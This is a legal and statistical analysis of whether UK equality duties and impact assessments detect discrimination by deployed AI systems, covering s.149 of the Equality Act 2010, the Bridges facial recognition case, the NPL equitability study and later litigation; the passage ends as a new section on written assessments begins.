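# Whether equality duties and impact assessments catch discrimination by deployed AI

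## What equality duties and impact assessments ask for

An equality duty is a legal obligation on public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes, ages and other groups. An impact assessment is a document setting out the likely effects of an organisation's plan, usually before the plan is carried out. Both were first used for ordinary policy decisions, such as closing a library or changing a benefit, and now also cover artificial intelligence (AI) systems that score, rank or identify people. How much they reveal about a system already in use depends partly on law and partly on statistics.

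Suppose a welfare department buys a model that scores every benefit claim for the risk of fraud or honest error. Staff investigate each claim that scores above a set threshold and withhold payment in the meantime. The department gives the model no data on race, but does give it postcode, household size and the number of recent changes of address. A year later, someone counts the flagged claims and finds that the model flags claimants from one ethnic group twice as often as other claimants. No one planned this, and without the count no one would know about it, including the people whose payments were withheld.

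### Direct and indirect discrimination

The *Equality Act 2010*, the main discrimination statute in England, Scotland and Wales, forbids discrimination based on nine protected characteristics: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of one of them. A line of code that added ten points to the score of every claimant of a given race would be a clear example. Good intentions would not be a defence, since section 13 of the Act lets a defendant justify direct discrimination as proportionate only when the characteristic is age.

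The invented department's legal problem, if it has one, is indirect discrimination, which means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it. Section 19 first requires that the department apply a "provision, criterion or practice" to people outside the group as well as inside it, and using one scoring model for all claimants easily fits that description. The practice must also put the group at a particular disadvantage compared with others, and put the individual claimant at that disadvantage too. The department is not liable if it can show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

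A twofold difference in flags is enough to start a legal inquiry but not to settle it. Stopping fraud is surely a legitimate aim, so the argument would be about whether the model is a proportionate way to do it. That depends on how many incorrect claims the model finds, how a mistaken flag affects a family waiting for money, and whether a method that flags groups more evenly would work about as well. These are largely questions of fact, and answering most of them requires numbers broken down by group.

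Under section 19A of the Act, in force since January 2024, a person outside the protected group can also claim if the practice puts them at substantively the same disadvantage. A white resident of a mostly Asian neighbourhood might thus have a case if a model raises scores for that postcode. The Act also protects disabled people from unfavourable treatment for something that arises from their disability, which could cover a model that counts missed appointments as a sign of fraud. Section 14, which covers direct discrimination because of a combination of two characteristics, such as race and sex, was still not in force in April 2026. An analyst who checks one characteristic at a time may miss a disparity that appears only among, say, Black women.

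### The duty to have due regard

These rules are prohibitions that apply to both private firms and public bodies. Their weakness is that they depend on a claimant to suspect the model, find out how it treats other people, and bring a case. A positive duty requires a public body to act earlier, whether or not anyone has complained. Britain's version is the public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010*. In April 2011 it replaced separate duties on race, disability and gender, which the Act's explanatory notes trace to three earlier statutes.

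Section 149 requires a public authority, in exercising its functions, to have due regard to three needs:

- **Eliminating discrimination**, along with harassment, victimisation and anything else the Act prohibits. The invented department would have to ask whether its model discriminates, directly or indirectly.
- **Advancing equality of opportunity** between those who have a given protected characteristic and those who lack it. This includes minimising disadvantages connected with the characteristic and meeting different needs. The department might ask whether disabled claimants can answer an investigator's letter in the time allowed.
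- **Fostering good relations** between such groups, by tackling prejudice and promoting understanding. A scheme that keeps sending investigators to the same few streets could damage those relations even if every visit had a reason.

Marriage and civil partnership counts only towards the first of these aims.

Due regard means rigorous and informed consideration, but it does not oblige the authority to reach a particular result. *Public Sector Equality Duty* (2023), the British government's non-statutory guidance for public authorities, leaves the decision-maker to decide how much weight to give equality. Under the guidance, a decision may disadvantage some people so long as the disadvantage is not unlawful discrimination. A public body can therefore run a system with a known disparity and still comply. South Wales Police breached the duty with facial recognition software that had no proven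 fault, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public Sector Equality Duty and bias in algorithms* (2020), a British government post.

The guidance is stricter on procedure. Officials must consider equality before and at the time of the decision, and the decision-maker cannot delegate this duty. An authority that lacks evidence about a group must identify the gap and fill it in a proportionate way. The duty continues after the decision. The last of the guidance's eight steps is to monitor actual outcomes and check whether the original assessment was correct.

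That last step matters a great deal for AI. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, points out that bias may build up as a system is used. Its *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2022) gives the example of a police force that trains facial recognition on images of the people it arrests, then uses the results to help decide where to send officers. An assessment written before the police start using the system could describe that risk but not measure its effect.

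The guidance is less strict about how an authority should find out. Ministers tell authorities to avoid "indiscriminate and resource-intensive approaches to collecting diversity data", especially where the data would not help. A nervous official could take this as a reason to collect nothing, but a department without ethnicity data cannot compare how often its model flags each ethnic group. That would be a poor reading in the invented case, because under the same guidance reform of a personal benefit would probably call for assessment in some depth, while buying office equipment would not.

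The duty applies to almost 200 authorities and categories of authority listed in Schedule 19 of the Act, such as police forces, local councils and state schools. It generally covers everything they do, including managing their own staff. Other organisations must comply only when they exercise public functions. In an example that Personnel Today, a trade publication, takes from EHRC guidance, a private company must comply when it runs a prison but not when it guards a supermarket. The Act makes exceptions for Parliament, judicial functions, the security services and some immigration work. Immigration officers, for instance, need not consider advancing equality of opportunity in relation to ethnic or national origin, but they must in relation to colour.

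Most companies that make or use AI are not subject to the duty. The supplier of the fraud model owes no duty under section 149 merely because it sold the model to a government department. Nor does a bank, landlord or private employer that buys similar software, although each must obey the prohibitions on discrimination. Only the public deployer owes the duty, even for software it may not understand. The EHRC's *Meeting your public sector equality duties*, on digital healthcare, confirms that the duty covers technologies already in use and those that others develop or operate on a public body's behalf. To meet the duty, the department needs information that the supplier has no equality duty to produce, so the purchase contract has to require it.

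The duty also has political opponents. Civil Service World's *Staff networks 'should be valued not denigrated'* (June 2026) reported that Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, planned to scrap it. Joy Morrissey, a Conservative backbencher, has put forward a *Public Sector Equality Duty (Repeal) Bill* (2026). Section 149 was still law in November 2026.

### The legal status of the written assessment

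An equality impact assessment is a document recording how a policy or system may affect people with protected characteristics and what the organisation will do about it. In England, the general duty does not require this or any other particular document or process, though many officials treat the assessment as the duty itself. The EHRC's *Specific Duties FAQs (England only)* describe due regard as a matter of informed decision-making. An email or minute written at the time is enough if it shows that the decision-maker considered the statutory aims.

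English bodies also have "specific duties", which vary with the number of staff and include publishing equality objectives at least every four years and information on compliance every year. None of these duties requires them to publish an equality impact assessment. The government warns in its guidance that the prospect of publication could have a "chilling effect" on what officials write down. This concern has some merit, since it is easier to write frankly about a system's faults for colleagues than for newspapers. But without a duty to publish, outsiders may have to use a freedom of information request or litigation to find out whether a record exists.

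Scotland and Wales have the same general duty but add firmer rules. Under regulation 5 of the *Equality Act 2010 (Specific Duties) (Scotland) Regulations 2012*, a listed authority must assess the impact of a proposed new or revised policy or practice, consider relevant evidence, take account of the results, and publish them within a reasonable period if it goes ahead. It must also make arrangements to review its existing policies and practices. An assessment is required only "where and to the extent necessary to fulfil the equality duty", which is open to argument. But deciding whether an assessment is necessary does not count as making one.

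The *Equality Act 2010 (Statutory Duties) (Wales) Regulations 2011* require Welsh authorities to make whatever arrangements they consider appropriate for assessing the likely impact of policies and monitoring their impact in operation. An authority must publish a report on an assessment only if the assessment shows a substantial impact on the authority's ability to comply with the general duty. The report must include the information the authority relied on and any decisions it took as a result.

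Northern Ireland has a separate regime under section 75 of the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*. Public authorities there generally submit an equality scheme to the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland for approval. The scheme must set out how the authority will assess and consult on the likely impact of its policies, monitor adverse impact, and publish the results of the assessments and monitoring. When it publishes an assessment, the authority must detail any consideration it gave to alternative policies and to measures that might reduce an adverse impact. Anyone directly affected by a breach of the scheme can complain to the Commission, which must investigate or explain why it will not.

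Of these impact assessment rules, only Northern Ireland's expressly provide for publishing monitoring results, which is where discrimination by a live system would show up. None specifies a statistical test. Stricter rules may not change much in practice. In Engender's *Joint Statement from Equality Stakeholders on the Public Sector Equality Duty* (2026), Scottish equality organisations called compliance poor and enforcement weak after 13 years of the Scottish regulations. These groups are campaigning for reform and give no compliance figures, so the statement is better evidence of dissatisfaction than of how many assessments are bad.

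Three other documents have similar names. A data protection impact assessment, which data protection law requires for high-risk uses of personal data, sets out risks to people's rights and measures to reduce those risks. An algorithmic impact assessment examines an automated system's purpose, data and likely effects, and its form varies from one government or company to another. The EU's AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers fundamental rights in general. An organisation may complete any of these without comparing error rates between ethnic groups.

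### Measuring a disparity

The table makes that comparison for the fraud model, using invented results for two groups of claimants and assuming that the department eventually learns the truth about every claim. The base rate, which is the share of a group's claims that are in fact wrong, is higher in Group B, perhaps because its members more often have irregular hours and earnings to report.

| | Group A | Group B |
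|---|---:|---:|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims (base rate) | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Claims flagged | 120 (12%) | 240 (24%) |
| Flagged claims that were wrong | 60 | 120 |
| Flagged claims that were correct | 60 | 120 |
| True positive rate | 60 of 100 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 60 of 900 (6.7%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| Precision | 60 of 120 (50%) | 120 of 240 (50%) |

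The true positive rate is the share of people who should be flagged that the system does flag. The false positive rate is the share of people who should not be flagged that the system flags anyway. Precision here is the share of flagged cases in which the investigator finds a wrong claim.

Relative likelihood is one group's rate of an outcome divided by the comparison group's rate. Group B's relative likelihood of a flag is 24 divided by 12, or 2.0. Among claimants who did nothing wrong, the relative likelihood of a flag is 15 divided by 6.7, or about 2.25. The ratio for precision is exactly 1.0.

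So an official can truthfully say that a flag is equally reliable for both groups, even though the model is more than twice as likely to put an honest claimant in Group B under investigation as an honest claimant in Group A. This is possible because the two measures have different denominators. Precision is the share of flagged people whose claims are incorrect, while the false positive rate is the share of people with correct claims who are flagged.

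The conflict follows from the definitions. For any group,

false positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate).

With a true positive rate of 60% and precision of 50% in both groups, the only term on the right that differs is the odds that a claim is wrong. Those odds are 100 to 900 in Group A and 200 to 800 in Group B, which is 2.25 times as high, so the false positive rates must differ by the same factor. The department could lower Group B's false positive rate to 6.7% and keep precision at 50%, but the model would then find only about 27% of the wrong claims in Group B, against 60% in Group A. Unless the base rates are equal or the model makes no false accusations, the two groups cannot have the same true positive rate, precision and false positive rate. Setting a separate threshold for each ethnic group would be a risky response, because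 the department would then be treating claimants differently by race, and section 149 does not permit conduct that the Act otherwise prohibits.

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American hiring practice, treats a ratio below 0.80 between two groups' rates as a disparity that needs attention. Some users add an upper limit of 1.25, the reciprocal of 0.80. Group B is flagged at twice Group A's rate, so the model fails badly with a ratio of 2.0. But the rule was first used for favourable outcomes, such as getting a job, and the favourable outcome here is not being flagged. That happens to 88% of Group A and 76% of Group B, a ratio of 0.86, so the model passes. When flags are rare, nearly everyone in both groups avoids one, so this ratio stays close to 1 even if one group is flagged far more often than the other.

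The Act does not specify which statistic to use or how large a difference counts as a "particular disadvantage". Whoever writes the assessment picks the statistic, and a department that wanted reassurance could report only precision. Real data are also less complete than the table, because a department mostly learns the truth only about claims it investigates. A base rate calculated from past investigations therefore reflects any unevenness in whom its staff chose to investigate.

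### Detecting, disclosing and correcting

"Catching" discrimination can mean detecting a disparity, disclosing it or correcting it. An organisation detects a disparity by measuring it, discloses it by telling the people affected, a regulator or the public, and corrects it by changing the system or the way staff use it, or by withdrawing the system, so that the disparity shrinks. An analyst in the invented department who drew up the table and filed it would only have detected the disparity. If the department then printed the table in its annual report but changed nothing, it would also have disclosed the disparity. In the EHRC's police example, the force realises that its system may be reinforcing bias, suspends it and monitors the replacement. The force detects the problem and starts to correct it, but the example doesn't mention telling the people whom officers had already arrested.

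Section 149 gives a public body good reason to look for a disparity, and under the guidance it should consider mitigation, but the duty alone cannot force it to remove any disparity it finds. To force removal, a claimant would usually have to rely on the prohibition of indirect discrimination and prove a particular disadvantage with figures that, in England, the department may never have published.

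## How courts have applied the equality duty to algorithms

*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) is still the main authority on how the public sector equality duty, in section 149, applies to an algorithm. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had no figures showing that the police force's software discriminated, but the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the duty because it had never properly checked whether it did.

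The force was trying out live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Software isolates each face in the video, converts it into measurements and scores its similarity to each photograph on the watchlist. If a score is above the threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether colleagues should approach the person. The force used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, usually with 400 to 800 people on the watchlist, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

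Bridges said that the cameras had filmed him twice, on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. With support from Liberty, a human rights organisation, he applied for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully, not whether its policy is good. Besides raising privacy and data protection, he argued that facial recognition software can misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often than others, and that the force had never had due regard to that risk. He did not allege that the force's software misidentified these groups more often, nor did he claim direct or indirect discrimination.

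### The 2017 assessment and the two judgments

The force had written an equality impact assessment in April 2017, as the trial was about to begin. The force headed it "Initial Assessment", meaning that a first look had raised no concerns it thought worth investigating, and never wrote another. Bridges's lawyers argued in writing that the document considered direct discrimination but ignored indirect discrimination. At the appeal hearing, however, they concentrated on the force's continuing failure to investigate. The judges therefore did not rule on what an adequate assessment would have contained, which makes the case better authority on a public body's duty to investigate than on the content of its assessments.

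Two High Court judges, sitting as a Divisional Court, had dismissed the whole claim in 2019. They found "an air of unreality" about the equality argument. They thought that nothing in April 2017 should have led the force to suspect that the software was less reliable for some groups, and that there was still no firm evidence that it was. Bridges's expert witness, the computer scientist Anil Jain, had explained that facial recognition software can become biased if some groups are poorly represented in the photographs used to train it. But Jain had no access to the training photographs for the force's software, NeoFace Watch, a product of the Japanese company NEC. He wrote that without them the force would struggle to confirm whether the software was biased, and the Divisional Court answered that the opposite was also true.

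The Court of Appeal thought this reasoning "put the cart before the horse". The positive duty exists to stop an authority from inadvertently overlooking information it should consider, including when a policy looks neutral. The judges traced the duty to the 1999 inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, which found institutional racism in the police investigation. They added that public concern about relations between the police and ethnic minorities had not diminished since.

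The judges took the detail of the duty from *R (Bracking) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2013), in which disabled people challenged the government's decision to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped pay for their care. Several of the principles they took from that case now appear in the government's guidance: the timing of the duty, the ban on delegating it, its continuing nature and the authority's freedom to decide how much weight equality deserves. The judges also stressed that an authority must exercise the duty in substance and with an open mind, not as a box-ticking exercise. An authority that lacks relevant material must acquire it, often by consulting the groups affected.

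South Wales Police lost mainly because it had not acquired the missing information that the equality duty required it to obtain. Authorities can still decide how much weight to give equality considerations, which limits how much a future claimant can gain from the judgment.

### Why the force's defences failed

The force relied heavily on its "human failsafe", which meant that no alert could lead to a stop unless two people, at least one of them a police officer, had decided to act on it. The Divisional Court was impressed by this. On appeal, the judges held that it was irrelevant, because an authority cannot learn whether its software is biased by checking individual alerts. They also observed that people make mistakes, which is why criminal courts warn juries about identification evidence. An officer's check may well prevent many wrongful stops, but no one had measured how many, or whether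 it prevented them equally well for women and men, or for Black and white people.

The supplier's assurances did not help the force either. Paul Roberts, a senior manager at the NEC group, said the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not disclose the exact make-up, scale or sources of the data, which he called commercially sensitive. Jain replied that this was not enough to show that the software was unbiased. The judges did not decide which man was right, because it is not a court's job in judicial review to settle technical disputes. They noted that the force had obtained Roberts's statement only to answer the lawsuit. NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but the duty belonged to the force, which had never satisfied itself, either directly or through someone independent, that the software was not biased.

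The Court of Appeal also held that, although the project was a trial, the duty applied in the same way as to anything else. It considered gathering information, if anything, more important at that stage, whereas the Divisional Court had thought it right to review a trial as events unfolded. The Court of Appeal's rule is sensible because an organisation can change or abandon a system much more easily before it has trained its staff and rewritten its procedures around it.

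The judges accepted that the duty "does not require the impossible". It requires an authority to take reasonable steps to find out what it does not yet know. They still concluded that the force had not "done all that they reasonably could".

### What 290 alerts could show

The force did have some statistics. Police constable Dominic Edgell had reviewed the deployments after the 2017 Champions League final, up to June 2018, and counted how many alerts were correct.

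| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alerts | 188 | 102 | 290 |
| True alerts | 64 | 18 | 82 |
| False alerts | 124 | 84 | 208 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 66% | 82% | 72% |

Edgell wrote that he had seen no bias based on gender or ethnicity, but the table shows that precision was 34% for men and 18% for women, so an alert about a woman was about half as likely to be right. The ratio of roughly 0.52 is far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

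The judgment contains no significance test of this gap. A standard comparison of two proportions gives a z-score of about 3.0 and a p-value of about 0.003, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about three times in a thousand if alerts about men and women were equally likely to be false. But the test is valid only if the alerts are independent of each other, and these were not. A number of the false alerts about women came mainly from two faces on the watchlist. The supplier calls such a person a "lamb", someone whose features are so generic that the software matches them to many other people. If as few as 21 of the 84 false alerts about women were repeat matches of this kind, removing them would raise the p-value above 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

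The gap might therefore reflect two unlucky watchlist entries more than a general weakness with women's faces. Even so, wrongly flagging women in the crowd was not harmless, and a force that knew about the two faces could have removed them from the watchlist or used better photographs.

Bridges's lawyers pointed out a deeper problem with the figures, and the judges agreed. The false positive rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of people who walked past the camera and were not on the watchlist, and the force did not know how many of those people were women. If 100,000 people walked past and half were women, the rate would be 0.17% for women and 0.25% for men. If only 30,000 were women, it would be 0.28% for women and 0.18% for men. The same 208 false alerts are therefore consistent with bias in either direction, depending on whether women made up more or less than about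 40% of the crowd.

The ethnicity figures are even less useful. Edgell classed 98% of the people in true alerts and 98.5% of those in false alerts as "white north European". No one can tell whether 98.5% is high or low without knowing the ethnic make-up of the crowd. The percentages also imply that only about five of the 290 alerts involved people from all other ethnic groups combined.

The force objected that it could not know who had passed the cameras because, to protect privacy, it deleted the data of people who did not match. The judges agreed that the information could not be obtained this way, but said the software might still have a built-in bias and somebody needed to test for it. They added that Edgell was not a technical expert on the software. One way to avoid the deletion problem is to recruit people of known sex and ethnicity, send them past the camera and count the errors.

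### What Bridges did not decide

The Court of Appeal did not find that the software was biased or that South Wales Police had discriminated against anyone, and it did not order the force to stop using the system. The court's only remedy was a declaration, a formal statement of the legal position, which the parties had agreed was sufficient. Its *Order* (2020) states that the force failed to comply with section 149 before or during the two deployments "and on an ongoing basis". Each side paid its own costs.

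In the same order, the court declared that the force's data protection impact assessment broke the law. The assessment failed because it assumed that the force was respecting the right to private life, when the force's rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had also criticised the assessment for leaving out racial and gender bias. The judges held that this criticism fell outside the ground of appeal, so they did not decide whether a data protection impact assessment has to address such bias.

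### The laboratory test of the NEC software

Leonards reports in *Police live facial recognition* that South Wales Police paused its use of the technology after the case. The Metropolitan Police in London, which used the same NEC software, obtained government funding for a test in August 2021. The two forces commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to carry it out, and the results appeared in March 2023, more than two and a half years after the judgment.

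Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, solved the denominator problem by recruiting the people to be recognised. The 405 recruits, aged 12 to 76, came mostly from agencies that supply acting extras, and some were police cadets. They stated their own ethnicity and gender. In the summer of 2022 they mingled with the crowds at five real police deployments, four in London and one in Cardiff, and had a barcode scanned each time they passed the cameras. The laboratory later replayed the video through the software. To measure how often the software recognised people on the watchlist, the laboratory added the recruits to it. To measure false alerts, it removed them and used a watchlist of about 178,000 police custody photographs of other people, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white faces. A watchlist that large produces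 more false alerts, which makes differences between groups easier to see.

The table gives results at the standard face-detection settings. A false match means the software matched a recruit to someone else's custody photograph.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate, 178,000 photographs | Estimated false positive rate, 10,000 photographs | Asian people with a false match | Black people with a false match | White people with a false match |
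|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | below 0.004% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 0.004% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

Lowering the threshold finds more wanted people but also raises more false alerts. At 0.56, the software falsely matched 22 of the 111 Black recruits and 3 of the 170 white recruits, so Black recruits were about 11 times as likely to be falsely matched. Mansfield found this difference statistically significant and recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where operationally possible. At 0.64, the software made no false matches but missed about one in five of the people it was supposed to find.

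The default threshold was 0.60. At that threshold, with slightly looser face-detection settings, the software found 89% of the people it should have found, and its estimated false positive rate on a watchlist of 10,000 was about 1 in 6,000. That rate would produce roughly four to six false alerts a day in crowds the size of those in the London test. Mansfield judged the system "equitable" at this threshold. Under the report's definition, a system is equitable if the groups show no difference, if the difference is not statistically significant, or if it is too small to matter in practice.

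The second alternative favours a system that makes few errors, because a test can easily miss a real difference when there are few errors to count. At 0.60 with the looser settings, seven recruits had false matches. None of them was white, although white recruits accounted for 45% of the walks past the cameras. If everyone had faced the same risk, the chance that none of the seven would be white was about 1.5%. All seven were also aged 21 to 30, an age group that made only 26% of the walks. These rough calculations exaggerate the evidence, because the patterns were chosen after the results were known. Still, they make it hard to read "not statistically significant" as "no difference". Mansfield also estimated rates for a typical London watchlist of 10,000 people, using the software's scores on still photographs. At 0.60, the estimated chance of a false match was between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in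 5,000 for Black men and women, and below 1 in 10,000 for white men and women.

The true positive rate, the share of people on the watchlist whom the software recognised, was 83% for Black women and 90% for everyone else, with a p-value of 0.051. The laboratory had set its cut-off at 0.05 in advance, so it was right to call the result non-significant, but a gap of seven percentage points in a group of 60 people surely justifies a larger test. A missed match is a different kind of error from a false alert, and it matters most to people whom the police are looking for because they are missing or vulnerable.

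None of this shows that South Wales Police discriminated in practice at a threshold of 0.60. With the force's typical watchlist of 1,000, estimated false positive rates were below 1 in 30,000 for every group even at 0.56, which makes the definition's third alternative, that a difference is too small to matter, quite persuasive. The test also left out the officer who reviews alerts, people of mixed ethnicity and the effect of old photographs. It used a much-improved version of the software, so it could not establish whether the version that scanned Bridges was biased. Earlier versions, which the Metropolitan Police tried between 2016 and 2019, found about 72% of watchlisted people and had a false positive rate of about 1 in 1,000, on watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000.

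The police summary, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, refers to "settings our algorithm can be operated at" where differences between groups are not statistically significant. Jeremy Vaughan, the chief constable of South Wales, made a broader claim, saying the study confirmed that the way his force used the technology "does not discriminate" (reported by Perala, 2023, in a biometrics trade publication). That is true only while the force keeps to the settings the laboratory approved, and only for the errors the laboratory measured.

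### Thompson and Carlo

In the next major challenge to live facial recognition, the claimants never raised the equality duty, so the case did not test whether the Metropolitan Police had learned from *Bridges*.

In February 2024 the system flagged Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old Black community worker, near London Bridge after wrongly matching him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but questioned him anyway, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson brought a judicial review with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties organisation. The court dismissed their claim in April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

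The police had replaced their policy in September 2024, and the claimants now argued only that the new one gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras, in breach of the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly. They did not dispute that the police could lawfully use the technology or argue that its use was disproportionate. The judges recorded that the claimants raised no issue under section 149.

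The claimants' barrister argued that officers with so much discretion might send the cameras disproportionately to areas where ethnic minorities live. Thompson had the same worry about places with large Black communities. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the legal test, but they found the risk of race discrimination "no more than faintly asserted" and were unwilling to rule against the police on "thin submissions". Their finding was about the argument, and they had no reason to examine whether the cameras' software made more mistakes with Black faces, or whether the police had checked.

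The judges also refused to admit the claimants' expert evidence, which concerned how much of London the policy covered, not bias. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, had calculated that the policy allowed cameras in up to 85% of the Metropolitan Police's area, and later that it allowed them along 62% of London's roads. The police said the crime hotspots where they could actually place cameras covered 7.6% of London. The judges considered this dispute irrelevant because the share of a city that a policy covers does not determine whether the policy is lawful. They repeated an earlier court's warning that judicial review rarely needs expert evidence, because the court does not decide the merits.

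This warning could matter in some future equality cases, but probably not all. In *Bridges*, Jain's evidence that common facial recognition systems can be biased helped to show what the police should have investigated, which is a point of law. Statistical evidence that a particular system flags too many Black people would be closer to the merits. A court might well tell the claimant to bring an indirect discrimination claim instead, since judicial review is better suited to showing that a public body failed to measure bias than to measuring it.

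The EHRC intervened in the case, and its statistician analysed police data. Across 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, the police scanned about 1.7 million faces, using watchlists that averaged 15,537 people. The figures the judges recorded include no error rates by ethnicity. The laboratory's estimates for London had quickly become outdated, because they assumed a watchlist of 10,000 and the false positive rate rises roughly in proportion to watchlist size.

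William Page, a law lecturer writing on the media law blog Inforrm, called the claimants' treatment of discrimination a "missed opportunity", given the obligations of the equality duty. Page also reported that Thompson intended to appeal. On 30 April 2026, Big Brother Watch was asking supporters to help fund the appeal (*Facial recognition fight is NOT over*, 2026). Even a successful appeal on the same grounds would clarify the limits of police discretion but leave *Bridges*' interpretation of the equality duty unchanged.

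Judges have had few other chances to develop the law. *AI and Policing*, a post on the barristers' information law blog Panopticon, describes *Thompson and Carlo* as the first time the courts had discussed public bodies' use of AI in decision-making since *Bridges*, more than five years earlier. On that account, *Bridges* was still the only judgment to have applied section 149 to such a system as of April 2026.

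### Challenges that ended without a judgment

Rulings are scarce partly because public bodies can withdraw a system or pay a claimant before a court rules. The best-known example is a tool that the Home Office used from 2015 to sort visa applications into green, amber and red streams. Nationality helped determine the colour, and officials scrutinised red applications most. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, brought a judicial review with the help of Foxglove, a legal campaign group. They argued that the tool discriminated directly by race, which in the *Equality Act 2010* includes nationality, and that it was circular, since past refusals helped mark a nationality as risky, which led to closer scrutiny and more refusals.

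In August 2020, a few days before the judgment in *Bridges*, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool and redesign the process, but did not accept the allegations. The immediate result was better for applicants than a declaration, because the sorting by nationality stopped. But no court decided whether the tool was lawful or whether the Home Office had given due regard to equality, and no judgment set out how differently the tool had treated people from different countries.

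Thompson's complaint about his own stop ended in a similar way. His original claim challenged the policy in force when officers questioned him. The police replaced that policy during the case, and in December 2024 the parties agreed that the claimants would withdraw this part of the claim and Thompson would receive a payment. As a result, no court ruled on the episode in which the system had made a mistake. Because of settlements like this, counting judgments understates how often legal pressure changes a system, and the next claimant has little law to rely on.

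### A duty to investigate, but not to fix

Soon after the appeal, Maxwell and Tomlinson argued in *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making* (2020) that *Bridges* had shifted the burden of testing from the public to the government. People affected by an algorithm rarely have its code, its training data or the money for an expert. If they had to prove bias before an authority had to check for it, the authority could protect itself by not checking. After *Bridges*, a credible risk of discrimination is enough to require an inquiry. The courts may also examine that inquiry closely. A public body can ordinarily decide how far to investigate unless its choice is irrational, but the judges in *Bridges* asked whether the police had done everything they reasonably could.

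Maxwell and Tomlinson found support in two foreign cases. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected to psychological and risk-assessment tools that researchers had developed and tested mainly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert could not prove that the tools were wrong about Indigenous prisoners, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for him because the prison service had long known of credible concerns about cultural bias and could feasibly have researched them. A court in The Hague considered SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit fraud. The government would not disclose how it worked, so the judges could not tell whether it was biased against migrants or poorer people. They counted that uncertainty against the government when they held that SyRI breached the right to private life.

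The comparison is fair on the burden of proof but less fair on what a public body must do once it finds a problem. The Canadian statute required the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. A service that discovers that a tool is inaccurate for Indigenous people can hardly satisfy that duty by noting the problem and continuing to use the tool. The Dutch case concerned a human right, which the state must respect. Section 149 requires only due regard, and the Court of Appeal in *Bridges* described it as a duty "of process and not outcome". Maxwell and Tomlinson describe a duty to "identify and address" algorithmic discrimination, but the judgment supports a duty to identify it much better than a duty to address it.

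The disabled claimants in *Bracking* won in 2013 because the government had not properly considered what closing the Independent Living Fund would do to them. The government then reconsidered, reached the same decision and closed the fund in 2015.

A similar case could arise if a police force read the laboratory's results and deliberately set its algorithm's threshold at 0.56 to find 94% of the people on its watchlist. It might record that Black passers-by will face more false alerts, note that an officer checks each one, and conclude that catching more suspects is worth it. The force would have a strong defence under section 149, since it would know far more than South Wales Police did in 2017 and would be entitled to decide how much weight to give equality. A claimant would have to argue indirect discrimination instead, and the force would have to justify its threshold. The case for relying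 on process alone looks even weaker when a body learns of bias and responds with paperwork. According to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, police chiefs updated their equality assessments for a biased face-search algorithm and declared themselves "confident" in existing safeguards.

The judges in *Bridges* said that process matters because good processes tend to produce better decisions and because they make public authorities accountable. The NEC test gives some support to both reasons, though it is not certain that the lawsuit caused the test. Before the case, South Wales Police had a constable's count of 290 alerts. Afterwards it had error rates by sex, age and ethnicity, a recommended threshold and a published report that its critics could use. A claimant who wanted to challenge a force for running the software at a threshold of 0.56 would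 now have much of the evidence that Bridges lacked.

How far the duty reaches beyond facial recognition is less certain. Jain could point to research showing bias in many systems of the same kind, but a council that buys a new model to predict which tenants will fall behind on rent may find no research on such models. Maxwell and Tomlinson recognised that a court might then expect less, although they thought the reasoning in *Bridges* favoured a demanding standard. Their view is the stronger one, because a duty that weakened whenever nobody had studied a type of system would give authorities less reason to test the systems they knew little about.

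## What written assessments contain and what they leave out

British officials usually record the inquiry that *Bridges* requires in an equality impact assessment, a written account of what the system does, whom it might affect and whether those effects are acceptable. Canada's federal departments instead fill in a questionnaire, and their score determines what else they must do.

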